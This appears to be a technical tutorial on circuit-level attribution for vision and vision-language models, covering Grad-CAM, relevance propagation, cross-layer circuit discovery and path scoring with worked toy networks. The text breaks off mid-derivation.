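# Tracing information flow across layers in vision and multimodal models with circuit-level attribution

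## Networks as graphs, and what it means to trace information through them

Neural networks that recognise images work in layers. Each layer transforms the numbers that the previous layer produced, and the last layer gives a score for every possible answer. Circuit-level attribution is a family of methods for finding which parts of such a network, and which connections between them, produced a particular score. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer what a trained network computes. Older methods such as Grad-CAM produce a heatmap of the image regions that raised the score for a class, but the heatmap does not show how information from those regions passed through the layers to the answer.

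### From pixels to an answer

A colour photograph enters a network as a grid of numbers with dimensions height × width × three colour channels. In a convolutional network, each layer slides small filters over this grid. At every position, the filter multiplies the values beneath it by its own weights, sums the products and adds a constant. The layer then passes the total through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. In *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on vision-language models, Vo (2026) writes the step as F(i, j) = σ((K ∗ I)(i, j) + b), where K is the filter, I the image, b the constant and σ the nonlinear function. Each filter produces one spatial map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Each map is a channel, and the next layer's filters take these channels as input.

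Early layers respond to edges and simple textures, while deeper layers respond to parts of objects. Near the end, a typical classifier averages each feature map over all positions and takes a weighted sum of the averages for each class. That sum is the class's logit, its raw score before the network converts the scores into probabilities.

The link between two channels is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined these grids in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They found that a 5 × 5 grid connects an early curve detector to a later one for the same orientation. The grid's positive weights lie along a curve, so the later unit fires when small pieces of curve line up.

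*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches instead of sliding filters across it. With patches 16 pixels wide, a common size, an image 224 pixels on a side gives 196 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The network also adds one extra token, the class token, to the sequence. The final classifier uses only this token, so information about a zebra in the patches must reach the class token to affect the classification.

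ViT-Base has 12 layers and represents each token as 768 numbers. Each layer has an attention block, which contains 12 heads, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. For every token, an attention head computes a set of weights over all the tokens and brings in a weighted mix of their contents. The MLP block processes each token separately, so information moves between patches only through the attention heads. One head can carry information across the whole image in a single step, whereas a convolutional filter reaches only as far as its own width.

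Both kinds of block add their output to the token's vector and leave the old contents in place. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a study of small language models, named this running sum the residual stream:

stream after a layer = stream before it + outputs of the layer's heads + output of its MLP block

This matters for tracing because layers that are far apart can be directly connected. What a head adds in layer 2 is still a separate term in the sum that layer 9 takes as input, despite the six layers between them.

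A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text. As *LatentLens* (2026) describes, such a model is usually built by training a connector between a trained vision encoder and a trained language model, often leaving both unchanged. In LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the connector is a single matrix that converts each image vector from the encoder into a vector of the same length as a word embedding. The language model then processes image tokens and word tokens as one sequence. Other designs, such as Flamingo, keep the image vectors outside the sequence and add attention layers to the language model so that text tokens can attend to them.

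The encoder in LLaVA comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that give matching images and captions similar vectors. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) uses the dot product of the image's vector and a text's vector as the logit for that text. This lets the researchers trace CLIP in the same way as an ordinary classifier.

### Nodes, edges, paths and circuits

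To represent a network as a graph, a researcher first chooses which units to treat as nodes, such as single neurons, channels, attention heads or MLP blocks. An edge runs from one node to a later node that receives its output. A path is a chain of edges from input to output, and a circuit is a small subgraph that accounts for one behaviour, such as recognising zebras.

In the graph that Żukowska and colleagues use for vision transformers, the nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and the edges are their contributions through the residual stream. ViT-Base has about 2,000 edges if the heads in each layer share a single receiving node. Testing these edges one at a time is slow but possible. There are too many paths to test that way, because at each layer a path can go through any one of 12 heads or bypass them all, and then go through the MLP block or bypass it. That makes 26 options per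 layer and 26¹², or roughly 10¹⁷, paths in all.

Given a photograph and a high zebra logit, there are four different things one might want to know:

- which pixels mattered
- which units mattered
- which connections carried the effect
- which whole paths carried it

An answer to one of these does not settle the next. Picture two tiny networks for recognising cars. In both, unit A responds to wheels and unit B to windows. Units C and D come after them and feed the car logit. Only the wiring in the middle differs:

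- Network 1: A → C → logit, and B → D → logit
- Network 2: A → D → logit, and B → C → logit

If every active unit passes on a value of 1, a photograph of a car gives a logit of 2 in both networks. Removing any single unit lowers the logit by 1 in either network, so ranking units by their individual effects doesn't distinguish the networks. Removing A and C together lowers the logit by 1 in Network 1, where both units are on the same route, but by 2 in Network 2, where they are on different routes. Blocking the wheel evidence halfway through requires knowing which of the two networks it is in.

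Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, found something close to this in full-size models. In DeepStack and Qwen3-VL, image vectors enter the language model at its input and again at several of its early layers. Du and colleagues recoloured one object in a photograph, sent the edited version to either the input or the later entries and the original to the other, and asked the model for the object's colour. In DeepStack, 63% of the answers changed when the later entries received the edit, compared with 5% when the input did. In two sizes of Qwen3-VL the pattern reversed, with 65–74% changing when the input received the edit and none when the later entries did. The two designs are not identical, since DeepStack's later entries carry sharper crops of the image and Qwen3-VL's carry features from the middle of the encoder, but the structure they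 share does not show which entry will have more effect on the answer.

A unit's score can also hide cancellation between its paths. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy network that computes d = a + b − ab, with a hidden unit c for the product. When a = 1 and b = 2, the output is d = 1. Input a adds 1 to the output directly. The product subtracts 2, and half of that is attributed to a, so a's two paths contribute +1 and −1. Its net score is zero even though both paths affect the output. Liu and colleagues found the same effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits, where one neuron was active on images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the logit for 3 because strong positive and negative paths from it cancelled.

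### Attribution and intervention

The scores come from two kinds of procedure. Attribution uses the activations and gradients from an ordinary run of the network. A unit's gradient is the rate at which the logit would change if the unit's activation rose by a tiny amount and the later layers responded as usual. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every unit. The simplest attribution score is a unit's gradient multiplied by its activation, or by the difference between its activation and some baseline.

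An intervention means changing something inside the network and running it again. The simplest kind is ablation, which replaces a unit's activation with a neutral value. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of the language model GPT-2 small, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used the unit's average activation over a reference set of inputs instead of zero. They argued that later units may depend on that average level, so setting the activation to zero can disrupt the network in ways unrelated to the information under study.

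A second kind, activation patching, takes the replacement value from a run on a different input. It needs a clean input that produces the behaviour and a corrupted one that lacks the relevant evidence. With text, swapping a name is enough. An image has no single token to swap, so Żukowska and colleagues use photographs in which software has replaced the zebra with plausible background.

The two procedures can give different results. Suppose a unit raises a logit by the amount of its activation, up to a maximum of 3, and its activation is 4. A tiny change in the activation doesn't change the logit, so the gradient is zero and so is the attribution score. But ablating the unit to zero lowers the logit by 3.

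Interventions also have a weakness, because they change the network being tested. Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output only when the heads that normally do so are disabled. Ablating the normal heads therefore makes them look less important than they are. Liu and colleagues object on these grounds that an intervention does not explain what a unit does in the unaltered network. Because scoring every unit with gradients takes little compute, researchers often use gradients to pick a candidate circuit, then test that circuit by ablation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

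### Faithfulness and completeness

Testing a circuit takes a measure of the behaviour, m. A common choice is a difference between two logits, for instance zebra minus horse. Faithfulness asks how much of the behaviour survives when only the circuit is left working and ablation has neutralised everything else:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

Here m(full) comes from the intact network and m(empty) from the network with every node ablated. If the intact network gives a difference of 8, the fully ablated one gives 2, and the circuit alone gives 6.5, then faithfulness is (6.5 − 2) / (8 − 2) = 0.75.

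Completeness uses the same formula for the opposite experiment, in which the researcher ablates the circuit and keeps the rest:

completeness = (m(full without circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

If the difference falls to 2.6 without the circuit, completeness is (2.6 − 2) / (8 − 2) = 0.1. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. Because lower is better, some papers report 1 − completeness, which would be 0.9 here. In the literature on gradients, "completeness" has an unrelated meaning, which is that attribution scores add up exactly to the output. "Conservation" is a less confusing name for that property.

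Both tests are needed because a network can be redundant. Suppose the network has two separate routes for recognising zebras, and either is enough by itself. A circuit containing only one route gives a difference of 8, so its faithfulness is 1. Without that circuit, the other route still gives 8, so completeness is also 1, the worst possible result. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), on language models, makes the related point that many circuits may reach a given faithfulness, but one that is also complete should be relatively unique.

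It is easier for a circuit to score well on completeness than on faithfulness, because almost any damage breaks a network. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses circuits of randomly chosen features as a control. On a standard vision transformer, these random circuits averaged 78% on 1 − completeness across circuit sizes, but only 30% on faithfulness. The paper also warns that both measures depend only on the final output, so a circuit can score well even if its internal connections are wrong.

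Faithfulness can also rise above 1. If a circuit omits the units that count against "zebra", the difference might be 9, and the formula gives 1.17. Some researchers cap such values at 1. Others don't use the ratio. Żukowska and colleagues, for example, call a circuit faithful if restricting the network to it lowers classification accuracy by no more than a small preset amount. Percentages from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

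### Neurons with several meanings

A graph of a network is easier to interpret if each node represents one thing, but single neurons often represent several. Olah and colleagues describe one such "polysemantic" neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. An edge from this neuron might carry evidence for a cat or a car, and if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the edge between them represents 25 possible connections. The same network contains a clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels, but the next layer spreads its signal across neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons.

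One response to polysemantic units is to look at edges, since a circuit can include one of a unit's connections and leave out another. Another is to replace neurons with learned features, usually from a sparse autoencoder, an added network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary. In blind ratings for *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, people found such features easier to interpret than neurons at every layer.

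The case for abandoning neurons as the unit of analysis is less settled in language models. Arora and colleagues found that a circuit of about 200 MLP neurons was nearly perfectly faithful and complete on a test of subject–verb agreement, and about as small as a circuit built from sparse-autoencoder features. Using *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) found that such features were no better than neurons for locating the variables a language model computes with. Neither result involved images, and a small circuit of neurons can still be hard to interpret if each neuron has several meanings.

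## From class activation maps to connections between units

The first class activation maps came from changing the order of a sum, the weighted sum of averaged feature maps that gives a typical image classifier its logit. Let A_k(i, j) be the value of channel k at position (i, j), Z the number of positions, and w_k the weight that connects channel k to the class "zebra". The zebra logit is then

logit = Σ_k w_k × (1/Z) Σ_ij A_k(i, j)

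Adding up the channels first and the positions second gives the same number:

logit = (1/Z) Σ_ij ( Σ_k w_k A_k(i, j) )

The inner sum now has one value for each position. Zhou and colleagues proposed plotting these values over the photograph as a class activation map (CAM). Each value, divided by Z, is exactly what that position adds to the logit.

CAM only works on networks that end in this way. A version of the classifier VGG-16 rebuilt for CAM misclassified 33.4% of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, against 30.4% for the original. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the rebuilding by replacing the weights with gradients:

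α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

heatmap(i, j) = ReLU( Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j) )

Here y is the logit. If the network ends in an average and a weighted sum, the gradient at every position is w_k/Z, so Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM apart from a constant factor and the ReLU.

The ReLU removes regions that count against the class. Without it, the error in locating objects rose from 60% to 75%. The ReLU therefore helps locate the zebra, but it is a poor choice for tracing a computation because evidence against an answer matters too. Grad-CAM also agreed only modestly with direct tests. When Selvaraju and colleagues masked patches of the image and recorded the change in the score, the rank correlation with Grad-CAM was 0.25, compared with 0.21 for CAM.

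Researchers still use Grad-CAM as a visual check. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares heatmaps from a full traffic-sign classifier with those from circuits inside it, but only as an informal illustration.

A heatmap of this kind highlights a region but doesn't show what the network detected there. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give the example of a bird, the Northern Flicker. The heatmap is strongest on its head, around a black eye and a red stripe, but the network could have relied on colour, shape or both. Heatmaps for other bird species also centre on the head or upper body.

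### Scoring a connection

Nothing in the Grad-CAM formula requires y to be a class score. Selvaraju and colleagues note that it can be any differentiable activation, and they also made heatmaps for generated captions and for answers to questions about a photograph. It can equally be the activation of a unit v in the middle of the network. Multiplying the activation of an earlier unit u by its gradient then scores the edge between them:

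score(u → v) = a_u × ∂a_v/∂a_u

This score is in units of v's activation. Multiplying it by the rate at which the output responds to v converts it into a contribution to the output:

score(u → v → y) = a_u × ∂a_v/∂a_u × ∂y/∂a_v

A network with four such edges is small enough to check by hand. Its earlier units are u1 = 2 and u2 = 1, and the rest follows from them:

- v1 = ReLU(u1 − u2) = 1
- v2 = ReLU(u1 + u2) = 3
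- y = 3·v1 + v2 = 6

| Edge | Activation × gradient × gradient | Score | Change in y if the edge carries zero instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 → v1 | 2 × 1 × 3 | 6 | −3 |
| u2 → v1 | 1 × (−1) × 3 | −3 | +3 |
| u1 → v2 | 2 × 1 × 1 | 2 | −2 |
| u2 → v2 | 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | −1 |

The scores add up to the output, 6. Unit u2 contributes −3 through one route and +1 through the other. A heatmap over u1 and u2 would show only the totals, 8 and −2.

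Three of the four scores match the effect of cutting the edge. The exception is u1 → v1, which has a score of 6 but an effect of only 3. Without u1, the input to v1 would be −1, but ReLU would keep the unit's output at zero, and the gradient does not account for this limit.

Strong inhibition can receive a score of zero. Suppose u2 is 3 instead of 1. Then v1 is ReLU(2 − 3) = 0, its gradient is zero, and both edges into it score zero. Yet cutting u2 → v1 would raise v1 to 2 and the output from 5 to 11. Integrated gradients averages gradients over inputs between a baseline and the image, which helps with units that have reached a ceiling. It does not help here if the baseline is zero, because shrinking u1 and u2 together keeps v1 at zero throughout.

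Real image classifiers do use inhibition. Liu and colleagues point out that in InceptionV1, wheels at the top or windows at the bottom inhibit the car detector. When inhibition outweighs excitation on an image, the detector is off and every edge into it scores zero, including the edges that turned it off.

The total of 6 matches the output partly because the network has no constants. If v1 were ReLU(u1 − u2 + 1), the output would be 9, but the edge scores would still add up to 6. The missing 3 comes from the constant, which is not on any edge from u1 or u2.

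### Selecting a circuit from the scores

A layer with 500 channels has 250,000 possible edges to another layer of the same size, so a method also needs a rule for choosing among them. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, proposed Cross-Layer Attribution, which needs only a few dozen images of a concept, the layers to search and the number of channels, k, to keep in each. It works as follows:

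1. For every pair of channels in successive layers, multiply the size of the earlier channel's activation by the gradient of the later channel's overall strength (the square root of the sum of its squared values). Average the result over the images.
2. In the first layer, keep the k channels with the largest total score towards the next layer. In each later layer, keep the k channels with the largest total score from the channels just chosen.
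3. Go back through the layers and choose again, this time by each channel's total score towards the channels kept in the layer above. Then go forward again, and repeat until the selection stops changing.

The procedure does not use the class score because Rajaram and colleagues wanted circuits for intermediate features, such as wheels, that may not correspond to any output. As a result, a strong edge may lead to a unit that the classifier hardly uses. In the four-edge network, the weight of 3 between v1 and the output would not affect the procedure's scores. Unit u2 would get −1 and +1, a total of zero, and with k = 1 the circuit would leave it out. Because the procedure keeps the largest totals, it tends to leave out channels that work mainly by inhibition.

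*Zoom In* reported a car circuit found by hand in InceptionV1. It consists of a car detector and the three channels in the previous layer with the largest weights into it, which respond to wheels, windows and car bodies. To check Cross-Layer Attribution against this circuit, Rajaram and colleagues ran it on 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, keeping five channels in each of three layers. The result included all four known channels, along with others that also respond to cars. This is good evidence that the scores find relevant units, but four channels are a small test, and nobody has established that the hand-found circuit was complete.

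In a second experiment, Rajaram and colleagues used a network whose intermediate concepts were known in advance. They retrained InceptionV1 on composite pictures of two objects, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas, where the correct class was the pair. They then looked for the circuit for each single object and cut the connections between its first two layers. To do this, they set the circuit's channels in the first layer to zero and restored the original activations of all channels outside the circuit in the second, so that only the circuit lost information.

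Cutting circuits found by Cross-Layer Attribution reduced accuracy on classes containing the target object far more than cutting the most active channels did. Cutting channels chosen at random or by the size of their weights had almost no effect. With the sports-car circuit cut, the model became about equally likely to give a picture showing both a sports car and a loafer any label that included a loafer, as expected if it could no longer recognize the sports car.

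The poor result for weights is a little surprising, because a person found the original car circuit by looking at large weights. But a weight is the same for every image, and a large one has no effect when its source channel is inactive. Selecting the most active channels has the opposite problem, because a channel can be very active without affecting the next layer. *EXP-CAM* (2025) learns a mask that keeps only the part of an image needed for the decision, then builds a graph from the masked image. It still ranks channels by activation before it scores the edges, and the comparison by Rajaram and colleagues suggests that this step may discard useful units.

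Rajaram and colleagues also used the same method to make CLIP less easily misled by text in images. CLIP can, for example, classify an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod. They tested the edit on photographs of red and green traffic lights with the name of the wrong colour written over them. To locate CLIP's text-detecting channels, they used a small set of images, including unrelated photographs with the words "red traffic light" or "green traffic light" pasted on. They then set those channels to zero and held the rest of the searched layers at their original values. Removing 6% of the edges in one layer raised accuracy on the misleading photographs from 3% to 87%.

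That is a large improvement, well above the 50% expected from guessing. But it came from a search over three layers and several circuit sizes. The test also has only two labels, so it would not detect damage to CLIP's other abilities.

### One image, many circuits

Cross-Layer Attribution merges everything its example images have in common into a single circuit. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) instead start from a single image and build many circuits, each meant to represent one concept in it. For a photograph of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits, including ones they labelled sky, flags and a clock.

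Each circuit starts at a root, a unit whose activation on this image ranks in the top 1% across the dataset. The method then searches for edges to units in the next layer, keeps those that pass two tests, and repeats the search from each added unit until it finds no more.

The first, the neuron sensitivity score, sets the source unit to zero, recomputes the next layer and records how far each target unit falls. It replaces any rise with zero, so it also omits inhibition, this time by design. It then divides each fall by the total fall, so the scores from one source add up to 1. This is a small ablation rather than a gradient, and it accounts for the floor of a ReLU. In the four-edge network, removing u1 lowers v1 by 1 and v2 by 2, which gives scores of 1/3 and 2/3. Removing u2 raises v1, so that edge gets zero and u2 → v2 gets the full score of 1.

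The second test is the semantic flow score, which compares the images that activate the two units most:

semantic flow = images in both top sets / images in the source's top set

Kwon and colleagues added the test because one unit can affect another even when a person would see no connection in meaning between them. The test makes the graphs easier to read, but it favours edges that pass a concept along over edges that combine concepts into new ones. For example, if the top images for a wheel detector are mostly bicycles, its edge to a car detector could fail the test even though the car detector depends on it.

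The threshold for the sensitivity score comes from a statistical method for extreme values, which models the upper tail of the scores and keeps those that stand out. The semantic flow score must exceed the average for the target layer.

To evaluate the circuits, Kwon and colleagues ablated them on 100 ImageNet photographs and recorded the average logit. They compared this with ablating equally many units chosen at random, or chosen only from outside the circuits:

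| Network | Intact | Without the circuits | Without random units | Without units outside the circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG-19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

The circuits clearly matter more than random units, although the gap is much smaller in MobileNetV3. For three transformers, Kwon and colleagues measured accuracy instead. Ablating the circuits lowered average accuracy from 74% to 40%, while ablating random units lowered it to 73%.

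Random units are a weak control because the circuits grow from units that are unusually active on the image, and setting a very active unit to zero has a larger effect than removing a quiet one. Equally active units from outside the circuit would have been a stronger control. Kwon and colleagues also describe the drop after ablating a circuit as a sign of faithfulness, but by the definitions used here it tests completeness. They did not run the networks with only the circuits intact, so the results do not show whether the circuits are sufficient.

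They also tested individual edges in the last block of ResNet-50, removing or inserting them in order of score. Cross-Layer Attribution did slightly better in this test, so the argument for the newer method is that its circuits are separate and easier to read.

### Backward rules that conserve the score

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which dates from 2015, starts with the output and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that. If unit i sends z_ij = a_i × w_ij to unit j, and z_j is the sum of everything j receives, then the share of j's relevance that goes to i is

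R(i ← j) = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

The relevance of i is the total it receives from all the units above it. Since the fractions z_ij / z_j add up to 1, each layer has the same total relevance as the one above. Because of this property, called conservation, each R(i ← j) can be used directly as an edge score.

In the four-edge network, the output of 6 divides into 3 for v1 and 3 for v2. Unit v1 receives 2 from u1 and −1 from u2, which sum to 1, so u1 gets 2/1 × 3 = 6 and u2 gets −1/1 × 3 = −3. Unit v2 passes down 2 and 1. These four numbers match those from activation times gradient, as they always do under this basic rule in a ReLU network without constants.

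Researchers usually modify the rule to make the heatmaps more stable. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a variant that gives extra weight to positive connections. Doubling every positive weight when dividing up the relevance changes the four edge scores from 6, −3, 2 and 1 to 4, −1, 2 and 1. Both sets add up to 6, because conservation fixes the total relevance but not how it is divided among the edges.

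*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) replaces these hand-made rules with an optimisation problem. It treats relevance as a flow that must balance at every hidden unit, like electric current at a junction, and selects the flow closest to a reference distribution. The solution is unique for a given reference, but a different reference gives a different rule, so researchers must still choose the reference.

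*RelP* (2025) applies LRP to circuit discovery in text-only language models. Arora and colleagues found that it selected more faithful edges than integrated gradients did on a test of subject–verb agreement. That result may not carry over to images.

### Following one channel

An ordinary LRP heatmap adds together all the relevance that reaches a pixel, whichever channels it came through. Achtibat and colleagues' Concept Relevance Propagation separates these contributions. During the backward pass, it sets the relevance of every channel in a chosen layer to zero except the one under study, then continues as usual. The resulting heatmap shows which parts of the image contributed to the class score through that channel.

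In the four-edge network, keeping only v1 gives u1 a relevance of 6 and u2 a relevance of −3. Keeping only v2 gives them relevances of 2 and 1. The two maps add up to the ordinary totals of 8 for u1 and −2 for u2. A researcher can also set conditions in several layers at once, for example to see only the relevance that passed through both a "fur" channel and the "dog" output.

Propagating relevance down just one layer, instead of all the way to the pixels, gives the edges of a graph. Each channel has many positions, so Achtibat and colleagues sum the relevance passing between two channels over all pairs of positions. They keep the strongest lower channels and repeat the step from each. In one example, they used a photograph of a bird called a bee-eater and started from a VGG-16 channel that responds to animals on branches. The graph led down to channels for horizontal pieces of wood and brown,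 knobby textures, and to channels for colourful feathers and threads. The edge values are computed from the network, but people name the channels by looking at example images, and Achtibat and colleagues describe such labels as subjective.

These graphs are specific to one image and one class, which matters because a channel can have different uses. Achtibat and colleagues found a channel in another version of VGG-16 that responds to thin white strokes. It picked up a watermark printed across the photograph for "safe", "whistle", "mop" and several other classes, but it also picked up whiskers for "puma" and the web itself for "spider web". Removing the channel to get rid of the watermark would therefore also damage its legitimate uses. In the photograph of the safe, the network still recognised the safe after the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark were set to zero, so high relevance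 did not mean that the prediction depended on them.

People seem to learn more from these explanations than from a single heatmap. Achtibat and colleagues asked 25 participants per method whether a black border around an image had influenced a classifier. With Concept Relevance Propagation and example images, participants recognised a real influence 89% of the time and correctly ruled one out 73% of the time, compared with 75% and 53% with Grad-CAM. Participants nevertheless rated the new explanations the least clear. The study tested heatmaps for single channels with examples, not the graphs, so it provides no direct evidence that people can use the graphs.

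### Splitting a neuron by its incoming edges

Edge scores can also help with neurons that have several meanings. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on each of two photographs, but its two incoming edges score 3 and 0 on the first and 0 and 3 on the second. The neuron is responding to different evidence in each photograph, which its activation alone doesn't show.

*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) splits neurons in the penultimate layer of ResNets, a family of convolutional classifiers, into "virtual neurons". For each neuron, it takes the 100 images that activate the neuron most and computes the activation times gradient of every unit in the layer below, with the neuron as the target. This gives each image a list of incoming edge scores. A clustering algorithm groups these lists, and each group becomes a virtual neuron. For a new image, the method computes the same list and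 assigns the image to the nearest group.

Dreyer and colleagues split one ResNet-50 neuron into groups for printed letters and orcas, and another into groups for lipstick and boars. They measured the quality of the splits by how similar the CLIP embeddings of the image crops were within each group. Groups based on edge scores were more uniform than groups based on the activations of the neuron's whole layer. They suggest this is because the layer's activations reflect everything in the photograph, including objects unrelated to the neuron.

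CLIP is an imperfect benchmark here. One neuron responded to triangular shapes in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP put the windmills and the dogs in separate groups, although the neuron was plausibly detecting the same thing in both. The number of groups is also fixed in advance, and a neuron that appeared to have three meanings did not split cleanly into two. The method's circuits are only one layer deep, so it would not separate two meanings that share their inputs in the layer below.

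### Positions, thresholds and layers

Convolutional channels are harder to attribute than single neurons because their effect can depend on position. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole map before multiplying it by the activations. Suppose a wheel channel raises a car score by 1 per unit of activation in the lower half of the image and lowers it by 1 in the upper half. The average gradient is zero, so the channel adds nothing to the heatmap, even for a photograph where its activation is 4 at the bottom and zero at the top. Multiplying the gradient by the activation at each position and then summing gives the correct contribution of 4. But positive and negative contributions can still cancel in that sum, for instance in a photograph with one car upright and another upside down.

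Thresholding can distort a graph even when every score is right, because it can keep large scores that mostly cancel and drop small ones that have the same sign. In the four-edge network, v1 and v2 each contribute 3 to the output, but the edges into v1 score 6 and −3, while those into v2 score 2 and 1. Keeping only edges with an absolute value of 3 or more would keep both edges into v1 and remove v2 completely.

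Each method also has a setting that determines the size of the result. Rajaram and colleagues name the fixed number of channels per layer as the main limitation of Cross-Layer Attribution, since nothing suggests that a concept needs the same number at every depth. In Granular Concept Circuits, the number of circuits found in an image depends partly on the settings. Accepting the top 10% of units as roots instead of the top 1% yields more circuits, some of them less relevant to the image, and Kwon and colleagues add that strict thresholds can split one concept across several circuits.

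Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM located objects progressively less well at earlier layers. In a graph of connections between units, the choice of layers also determines what counts as an edge and what computation lies inside it. In ResNets, Kwon and colleagues place their nodes at the ends of blocks that each contain several convolutions, so a single edge covers many routes. In transformers, their nodes are neurons inside the MLP blocks, so the attention heads, the only parts that move information between patches, are hidden inside the edges. Żukowska and colleagues make a similar but broader criticism that earlier methods for vision find important neurons or features but do not model the connections through the residual stream.

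Nor are scores from different layers always on the same scale. Xiong and colleagues address this by normalising LRP so that the relevance in every layer adds up to 1, and then define a joint relevance for units in different layers, which counts only the relevance that passes through all of them. They compare it with an ablation measure. For two units A and C and an output f, this is

joint contribution = f(intact) − f(without A) − f(without C) + f(without both)

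For the two small car networks from the previous section, the result is 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 when A feeds C, and 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 when A and C are on separate routes.

For channels in different layers of VGG-16, joint relevance had a correlation of 0.53 with this measure. Adding the channels' separate LRP scores gave a correlation of almost zero, as one might expect, since the sum contains no information about whether the two are connected. When Xiong and colleagues grouped the channels into clusters, the gap narrowed to 0.40 for joint relevance and 0.33 for the sum. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, joint relevance had a correlation of 0.95 for units in two layers but only 0.45 for units in three.

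## Scoring whole paths from input to output

An edge's score is the sum of the contributions from every path that uses the edge. Suppose units A and B both feed unit V, V feeds units C and D, and all four edges score 2. The edge scores would be the same whether all of A's signal goes on to C and all of B's to D, the reverse happens, or each signal splits evenly between C and D.

For a single image, gradients are enough to determine how A's signal and B's signal split between C and D. V passes on one number whatever its source, so both signals split in the same proportions. Averaging edge scores over several images loses this information. If A and C are active on half the images and B and D on the other half, A's signal never reaches D, but the averaged scores don't show this.

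Scoring each path separately would avoid the problem, but there are far more paths than edges. A small handwritten-digit classifier with 784 input pixels and three hidden layers of 128 neurons has about 133,000 edges and 1.6 billion paths leading to each logit. A fourth hidden layer of the same size would add 16,384 edges but multiply the number of paths by 128.

### Integrated gradients and neuron conductance

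The path score builds on integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The method averages a pixel's gradient over a series of inputs that runs in a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the photograph:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂x_i dα

Here x is the photograph, x′ is the baseline and y is the output. The gradient is evaluated at the input x′ + α(x − x′), which equals the baseline when α = 0 and the photograph when α = 1.

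Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a unit h = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises with x until it reaches a ceiling of 1. If x goes from a baseline of 0 to 2, h goes from 0 to 1, but its gradient at x = 2 is zero. The gradient is 1 for the first half of that range and 0 for the second, so it averages ½. Multiplying the change in x by this average gives a score of 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole change in h.

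The pixel scores add up to the change in the output between the baseline and the photograph, so the method has the conservation property. In practice, a sum over discrete steps replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximated the integral to within 5%, and they recommend checking that the scores add up to roughly the change in the output.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the method to hidden units. The conductance of a unit v is the part of the integrated gradients that flows through v:

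conductance(v) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂v × ∂v/∂x_i dα

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, noticed that the sum over pixels is simply the rate at which v changes along the line:

conductance(v) = ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂v × dv/dα dα

One can therefore move from the baseline to the photograph in small steps, multiply each change in v by the output's gradient with respect to v at that step, and add up the products. The conductances of all the units in a layer again add up to the change in the output.

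Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on 100 photographs with GoogLeNet, an image classifier with 5,484 filters in the layers they studied. Ablating an average of 3.7 of the filters with the highest conductance was enough to change the predicted class. When filters were ablated one at a time, the effect had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance and 0.92 with activation times gradient. They argue that this test favours the simpler score because removing one filter is much like taking a gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues ablated a tenth of a layer's neurons together in a handwritten-digit classifier, and the two kinds of score predicted the result about equally well. Conductance did not predict the effect of ablation better in either test, so its main advantage is conservation.

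### From a unit's score to a path's score

By the chain rule, the gradient of the output with respect to a pixel is a sum over all the paths between them. Each path adds the product of the gradients along its edges. Integrating each product separately gives every path its own score. For a path from pixel x through units u and v to the output y, this is

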